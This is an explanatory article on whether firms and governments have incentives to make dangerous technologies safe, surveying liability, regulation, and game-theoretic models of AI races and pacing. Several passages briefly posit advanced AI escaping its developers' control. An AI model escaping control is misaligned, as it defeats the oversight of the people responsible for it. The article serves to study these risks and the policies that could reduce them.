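# Incentives of firms and governments to deploy dangerous technologies safely

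## Why the controller of a dangerous technology might not make it safe

A few firms and governments hold technologies that could harm people far outside their own organizations. These include nuclear weapons and reactors, laboratory work on dangerous microbes and, most recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each holder must decide how much to spend on preventing harm. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have studied whether the holder's own gains and losses lead it to spend enough. They disagree, partly because the answer depends on the technology, the laws that govern it and the number of rivals.

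The *controller* of a technology is the firm or government that decides whether, when and how people use or release it. *Safety effort* is the money, time, computing power or product performance that the controller gives up to make harm less likely. When a decision harms people other than the decision-maker, economists call that harm an *externality*. A controller has a *short horizon* if it gives little weight to results that come after the next election, earnings report, funding round or end of tenure. A *race* is a contest in which finishing first brings a large extra reward. Most of these technologies are *dual-use*, meaning that people can use them for good or harm, so giving them up would also mean losing their benefits. Some, especially AI, may also be *transformative*, meaning that they have so many uses that they could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

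### Customers, liability and regulation

In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation give firms commercial reasons to make safe products, according to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers pay less for a product they think is unsafe, and they remember accidents. Courts can make a firm pay for injuries, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they use it as a worst case because the other motives of managers and staff mostly favour more care. They claim that AI companies face the same pressures as other firms, but that these pressures are weaker.

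Pressure from customers works if customers can judge the danger. An airline passenger cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane, and the buyer of a machine-learning system has a similar problem, particularly as its developers often cannot explain why it gave a certain output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, adds that developers keep much of what they know private, including what data they used and what safety problems arose during development. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is a poor method if the first serious accident does irreversible harm. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers.

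Liability gives a firm too little incentive to be safe when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, having no more to lose. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that it ought not to build because the plant could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. Insurance could correct this, but only up to the amount insurers can cover. Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains models among the most capable in the world), warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed that amount, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human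 extinction*, found in the same filing a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing acknowledges how large the harm could be, but it is little evidence of how likely the harm is, because companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Regulation tends to lag behind new technology. The best AI systems improve from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while major laws take years to draft, negotiate and bring into force. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power while it answers, which these rules do not count. Regulators also depend on the industry for much of their information, and Askell and colleagues point out that a regulator who cannot assess a system may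 be too strict as easily as too lax. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, which gives countries some reason to keep their rules loose.

### A measure that society wants and the firm declines

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $500 billion of harm. On average it prevents $5 billion of harm, so society comes out $4 billion ahead. Now suppose the firm that must pay for the measure would bear only 2% of the harm, perhaps because it has only $10 billion to lose. The firm would be spending $1 billion to avoid an average loss of $100 million, so it declines, even if nobody there is malicious or wrong about the odds.

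A short horizon weakens the incentive further. If half the risk falls after the present managers have left, and they ignore what happens then, they count only $50 million of the gain from safety. They would refuse to pay more than that for a safety measure worth $5 billion to everyone together.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how far incentives might have to move. At a price of $1 billion, the firm buys the measure only if it bears at least 20% of the harm, or 40% when the managers' short horizon halves the gain. A new liability law that raised the firm's share from 2% to 10% would be a large reform by most standards, but the firm would still not buy the measure. It would start to buy cheaper ones.

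### How a government's position differs

A government is responsible, at least in principle, for harm to all its citizens, so it ought to count much more of the $500 billion than a firm would. If 40% of the harm fell inside the country, the measure would be worth $2 billion to that country. A government that cared equally about all its citizens would pay for it, but harm abroad would still be an externality.

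Elections weaken this advantage. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in the United States with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage, three times the return in the example above. A voter who cannot tell whether a flood programme works may sensibly reward the help he can see. Voters have even less evidence for judging preparation for a disaster that has never happened than for floods and storms, which recur.

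A government cannot go bankrupt in the way that a careless firm can, and a fine on a public agency mostly moves public money from one account to another. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) found that public bodies broke American clean air and safe drinking water laws significantly more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) lists the facilities as power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and reports that Konisky cautioned against simple conclusions. Routine pollution also differs from a weapons programme, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that public ownership would solve the problem by removing the profit motive.

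Secrecy and rivalry matter more for governments than for most firms. Voters and courts cannot punish carelessness they never hear about, and Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would do so quickly, secretly and without public input. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies and governments using rivalry between nations to justify dismantling existing controls. It gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race.

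### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Whether rivalry leaves a careful controller no choice depends on what each rival would do if it were sure the other would show restraint. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look similar from outside. The numbers below represent how well each of two rivals does, with higher numbers being better.

| What the rivals do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
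|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other holds back | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. In a *coordination game*, each side does better by holding back if the other does, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and races only if it expects the other to race. This game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both sides hold back, and in the other, both race. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma and think it better describes a contest over superintelligence, because a state that wins such a contest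 may lose control of what it has built.

Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. In the coordination game, holding back yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 3*p* for every value of *p*. Trusting the other side to hold back is therefore not enough in that game, and someone has to change the payoffs.

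Askell and colleagues name five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate, meaning to keep up an acceptable level of safety effort while still competing on everything else. Each factor corresponds to a quantity in the sum just given. High trust is a larger *p*. Shared upside is a better result when both companies hold back (the 3). Low exposure is a smaller loss for a company that holds back while its rival races (the 0). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates this with the European rule on lead-free solder, under which manufacturers that kept using lead could not sell in the EU and so took little business from those that had switched. Low advantage is a smaller gain from racing alone (the 2). For example, a maker of non-standard USB plugs gains little because its plugs fit almost nothing. Shared downside is a worse result when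 both race (the 1). The accident at Three Mile Island hurt the standing of every American nuclear operator, and the industry set up its own inspection body afterwards. In the coordination game above, raising the 3 to 4, raising the 0 to 0.5, lowering the 2 to 1 or lowering the 1 to 0.5 would each cut the trust required from one half to one third.

Real controllers sometimes talk like players in a coordination game. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as ruling out *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up, unless the whole industry does it. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing, since it gives up nothing by offering restraint on a condition it expects won't be met.

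A state can also race while fully aware of the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Given the 10% risk from its own system, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese system was below 10%.

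All of this assumes that there is a race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be, because companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that they often do better than the first to enter. If coming first brings little advantage, companies have little reason to cut corners on safety to do it.

### Reasons to expect care

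Many industries, including airlines and drug makers, compete hard and are still fairly safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that races to the bottom on safety are common, and list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Firms in these industries could leave other people to bear the cost of poor safety, and they argue that the races ended once regulation made the firms bear it themselves. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

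Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of this difference in fortunes. There are too few companies to prove it, but the mechanism is plausible, because everyone can see which company's car has crashed and a regulator can act at once. They give social media as a counterexample, since researchers still dispute what harm the feeds do and the companies have arguably put too little into safety. Their argument therefore seems strongest for accidents that are frequent, traceable and limited in size. If a technology's first serious accident costs $500 billion, firms and regulators have little opportunity to learn from accidents in this way.

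They worry less about states than many writers do, because a careless domestic rollout mostly harms the state's own citizens. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in the same way to build nuclear power. But their argument leaves out military AI, where rivalry between states is likely to be sharpest.

Competition can increase safety effort. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of an AI model and several competing firms that use it. Errors cost these firms money, so a safer system lowers a firm's costs and helps it win sales. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of the improvement. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

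A controller would suffer in a catastrophe too. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicts that developers will want to avoid an AI accident like Three Mile Island because of the backlash. Another predicts that firms will release models even when they privately understand that outsized harm is probable. The teaching team at AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that self-preservation might be nearly enough incentive for safety if something restrained competition.

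The worked example supports this up to a point. If the disaster would wipe out a firm worth $200 billion, the $1 billion measure saves its owners $2 billion on average, so they should buy it. But they can't lose more than $200 billion, however bad the disaster is. If the harm were $50 trillion, removing the 1% chance would be worth $500 billion to society and still only $2 billion to them. If the disaster would kill the controller along with everybody else, the controller could hardly have a stronger selfish reason to be careful. The remaining danger would be error: the controller may wrongly believe its system is safe, or believe that someone less careful is about to release one anyway. Making a firm pay for harm does little to prevent an honest mistake, and better testing is a more natural remedy.

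Arguments like these show what could happen, but evidence is needed to estimate how often it does. That evidence comes from formal models, experiments and war games, statistics from other hazardous industries, the history of nuclear and biological technology, the recorded conduct of AI companies and governments, and studies of power concentrated among very few people. The assumptions in formal models are explicit, but the models cannot test them. Historical evidence is based on real decisions, but there are not many to study.

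## Models of how competition lowers safety

In the simplest formal models of a race, each competitor chooses once how much speed to give up for safety and cannot change that choice after seeing what the others have done. These models leave out much of real rivalry, but they let researchers calculate how much competition would lower safety and which changes would raise it again.

### The leader, the follower and the gap between them

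Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The probability that its AI works is the winning team's *s*. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins every team.

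A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower therefore overtakes if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning,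 so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, to the follower. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

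Firms can reduce enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a contract under which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. With the same gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, suppose the firms pledge half of the prize. If they value the donation as highly as their own profit, enmity is in effect halved and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If they consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster falls only to 68%. Bova and colleagues calculate that firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt enforcement of the contract in court.

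### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everybody's |
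|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' positions in the race can increase the danger by giving some teams a reason to cut safety. Without it, a team has to pick a safety level that suits an average position. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

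Extra teams raise the danger because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. When teams know nobody's capability, a fully safe team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. With two teams, it wins half the time, so its expected loss from the cut is also half a point, and it has no reason to go lower. With five teams, it wins a fifth of the time, so the expected loss is a fifth of a point, and the team gains by cutting safety until it reaches 0.4. When teams know everybody's capability, a crowded race is dangerous because the best two teams are closer in capability. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

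Both effects can reverse. If capabilities range only up to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 67% when both capabilities are public. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

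The danger of public knowledge also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. If luck matters a lot, public knowledge makes the race safer.

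### Racing for a prize with negative value

Competition lowers safety partly because firms have limited resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

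*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of the work, described two opposing effects of adding firms to the race. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to hurry. But each firm is also less likely to reach AGI first, and its own recklessness matters only if it does, so it has less reason to be careful. On balance, total speed rises, and so does the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

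Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. To see how this can be rational, suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gets a prize worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 20 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would do better to stop. But a firm whose rival wins expects −8, and dropping out would not protect it. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a separate two-player model with a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as possible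 despite an expected loss.

The same threshold matters for limits on chips or money. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. When the number of firms is above the threshold, it raises the risk. A government that rationed computing power could make a small industry less safe, although it would delay AGI.

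### The number of competitors

By contrast, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the risk of catastrophe is higher with two competitors than with ten, although a player with no competitors would be more careful. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player who is more careful than a rival gives up strength without reducing the risk. All the players therefore choose equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

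In one of Polborn's examples, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a player who is 10% stronger than a single rival has odds of about 17 to 1 of winning. In the safest equilibrium, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because restraint by one player alone achieves nothing. If strength matters much less, so that a 10% advantage gives odds of only 4 to 3, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7% with two players and 3% with ten.

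The models differ on the effect of adding rivals because they make different assumptions about when a careless competitor does harm. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it does harm only if it finishes first. A firm with nine rivals will probably lose, so it discounts the danger of its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a careless player endangers everyone even if it loses, and being wiped out is just as bad with nine rivals as with one. The benefit of being slightly stronger shrinks as rivals join, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest.

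The right assumption for AI depends on the type of accident. If a system could escape while its developer is still testing it, even a company in fifth place could cause an accident, as in Polborn's model. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, the other models fit better. The case for merging AI companies to improve safety depends on which assumption is correct, and none of the models can be used to determine that.

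Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe technology now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, and if this advantage is large enough, both firms release too soon. But if their technologies are similar and testing is unreliable, each may wait to learn from the other's experience, even when their combined profits would be higher if both released early. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which may not be possible with the worst accidents.

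### How much a race speeds things up

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster rivals go than they would under a *common rule*, one limit that binds all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, to *capability research*, or building stronger AI. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means spending longer with each model along the way.

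Each company goes faster than the three would choose together, for two reasons. First, each wants commercial leadership. One of the three will win it at any speed, so arriving sooner only takes it from a rival, but each company still has reason to hurry. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three companies, and each considers only its own loss when choosing its speed.

Gan compares these forces by asking how much safety a company demands in return for one more month of delay. The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Let *V* be the amount by which an extra month lowers the total hazard over the period. A racing company counts only *V*/*N* of this, where *N* is the number of companies. On the other side are *r*, the cost of receiving its profits a month later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, the cost of falling behind in the contest. Here π is the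 prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. Multiplying both sides by *N* shows that the company accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

In the baseline, *r* is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, so a racing company would delay by a month only if that reduced the hazard by at least about 8.3%. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that threshold. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, the companies would delay by a month for a reduction of 0.25%.

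| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The companies can still finish with a research share of only 0.06% because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, which makes it nearly 3,000 times greater after 69 months. It is unclear who would pay for this growth if models were improving so slowly. The rule that adds at most a year seems closer to anything a government might try, but it removes less than half as much risk as the full rule.

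The contest's measured importance depends on which force is removed first. If speed stops affecting the prize while companies still ignore part of the hazard they create, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If each company first has to count the whole hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that adds only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the forces multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates needs only a third as much reward for speed to justify the same risk. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement.

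In this model, adding companies raises the risk from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. Gan assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are, so each company's share of it shrinks as rivals join. If each company instead adds its own fixed hazard, companies may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five companies.

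### One company's restraint, open source and audits

If one company alone cuts its research to the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan does not think a pledge by all the companies would hold either, because each would gain by breaking it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments, and expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly promises to.

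In Gan's model, publishing all capability research immediately would work as well as a common rule. No company could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so a company weighing the risk of going faster would face the whole hazard. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge, because the teams in their model learn how capable a rival is without gaining any of its capability. Gan writes that real publication falls short because companies publish late and keep some research private, and because their findings also reach rivals abroad, which the model leaves out.

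Safety audits do not slow the race if companies remain free to set their own speed, as they do under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. Each company still gains as much as before from arriving first. Audits could reduce risk by making companies do more safety research, but companies would offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. In one calculation, if every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing companies raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. An audit that could hold back a model's release might reduce risk more, because a company that failed it would lose part of its lead. The calculation does not include such audits.

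### Where the numbers come from

Gan's 18 months and 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. Gan also takes from it the number of companies and the judgement that stricter regulation would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a year's pause and derives the productivity of safety research from it. Gan also assumes the prize's share of industry value and that racing companies spend 50% on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose this level. If the contest were half as strong, racing companies would spend 8% and face a 49% chance of catastrophe.

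Gan also refits the model assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%. The contest's average share over both orders of removal falls to 44%, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. The direction of the result is unchanged, but the case for concentrating on the prize is weaker.

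If the chance of disaster is below about 12%, companies choose a speed above 50% however weak the competition. They would do so even if speed won them nothing, because the danger is too small to slow them. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to an uncontrolled takeoff, for which the figure should be higher, but they make it hard to treat 75% as a neutral starting point.

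The common rule in these calculations is also best only for the companies. It does not account for what customers would lose by waiting for better models, which would favour more speed, or for what everybody else would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour less.

These models show that competitors who all fear a disaster can still choose to make it likely, which weakens the argument that self-preservation will keep AI companies careful. But whether competition lowers or raises safety depends on who pays for accidents. In Tsoy's model, where ordinary errors cost firms money, competition increased safety spending. For catastrophes, the size of the effect depends mainly on how much business a firm gains from a month's lead and how much an extra month of safety work reduces the danger. Gan had no measurements of either.

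## Models of when rivals slow down

In most of the models above, rivals set their speed or safety once and cannot react to each other. Real competitors can sometimes see a rival slow down and respond. Several recent models allow for this, and in some of them two self-interested rivals choose restraint without a law or treaty.

### A race that each firm can leave once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped, because the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

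Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops advancing the technology. The technology then never goes beyond the point where even a firm pulling ahead of its rival would lose more to the danger than it gained in profit. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. Before that point, a firm that sees its rival stop prefers to carry on alone for a while and take its customers. A firm that kept assuming, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop would go as far as the same point, because it would keep expecting to pull ahead and so overestimate what it gains by continuing.

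The technology also always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, because the model assumes that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's reason to advance. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm with no serious rival.

In one of their examples, a firm's own progress improves its product, which raises its profit at a rate of 30% a year. If the firms are level, progress also takes customers from the rival, which adds another 50%. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The table applies their formulas to this example, assuming the unit of time is a year.

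| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms if they could bind themselves to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit (a monopolist) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit (a firm that thinks its rival is about to stop) | 3.5 | 78% |

In one equilibrium of this example, both firms go to the upper limit. Each goes further to win customers, but neither wins any because the other does the same. Both firms eventually stop out of self-interest, but only after a disaster has become likely.

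### Slow detection and low trust

If firms learn of each other's decisions late, the upper limit no longer holds. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although there are still others in which both firms stop. With a shorter delay, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, so the two may wait for each other and go past the limit.

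Firms that trust each other can end up racing endlessly only if they take very long to discover that a rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 1 a year, so a disaster comes after one year of racing on average. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if the discovery takes more than 15 years on average.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium leads to disaster if each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they race forever. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises. The limit is about 71% if each firm thinks the other has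 a 20% chance of being rational, and about 4% if each thinks the chance is 50%.

These requirements look easy to meet only because racing is so deadly in the example that a firm gives up little by betting that its rival will be sensible. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the formulas imply that every equilibrium leads to disaster unless that chance is at least 38%.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also make matters worse. At a trust level of 8%, rational firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival follows quickly.

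These results depend on the danger ending when development ends. If a technology remains dangerous after everyone stops advancing it, a firm that stops avoids only the increase in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case a severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. A firm that already faces a high risk of ruin also has less future profit to protect, which makes it less careful.

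### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a less extreme form of restraint than a permanent stop. Its two firms can change speed whenever they like, from a full pause to top speed. The paper appeared in September 2026, the month Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for pacing.

The model has a *safety threshold*, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms face a hazard whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and no risk otherwise. If the firms pause while above it, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

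A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both advance at top speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. Suppose two tied firms start at the threshold, the hazard above it is a constant λ, and both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

If they pace, advancing together at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk. Each firm is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If they race, their profits grow at α − β but a disaster may end them, so each is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which means that

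λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the two firms gain from pacing together once the hazard exceeds 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing has more to lose. It gives up growth at rate (1 − *g*)α, since its rival's progress hurts it either way, so it slows down alone only if the hazard exceeds that rate. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, this threshold is 0.25 a year. The table adds a discount rate of 25% a year.

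| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value of racing together, in years of current profit | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Either |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

In the top row, each firm does better if both race than if both pace, even though the chance of disaster over ten years is 39%, so the firms have nothing to gain from an agreement to pace. The rest of society might gain from one, but the firms do not count the harm to anyone else. In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each races if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can sustain pacing here by threatening to race forever once either of them races.

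Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not slow down if they start too far ahead of the threshold. In the middle row, two tied firms would pause to let safety research catch up if that took up to about 1.3 years, but would race if it took longer. An industry could therefore miss the period when a pause is in its own interest.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard needed for joint pacing falls from 0.1 to 0.04 a year. The model treats this speed as fixed, so firms cannot raise it by spending more on safety. It also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. If two AI companies disagreed about that, they could also disagree about whether a firm was pacing or racing.

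### Progress that rivals cannot see

An AI company can use a model internally for months before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible, earns money and creates risk. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival slows down, and by the time the rival finds out, it can no longer catch up.

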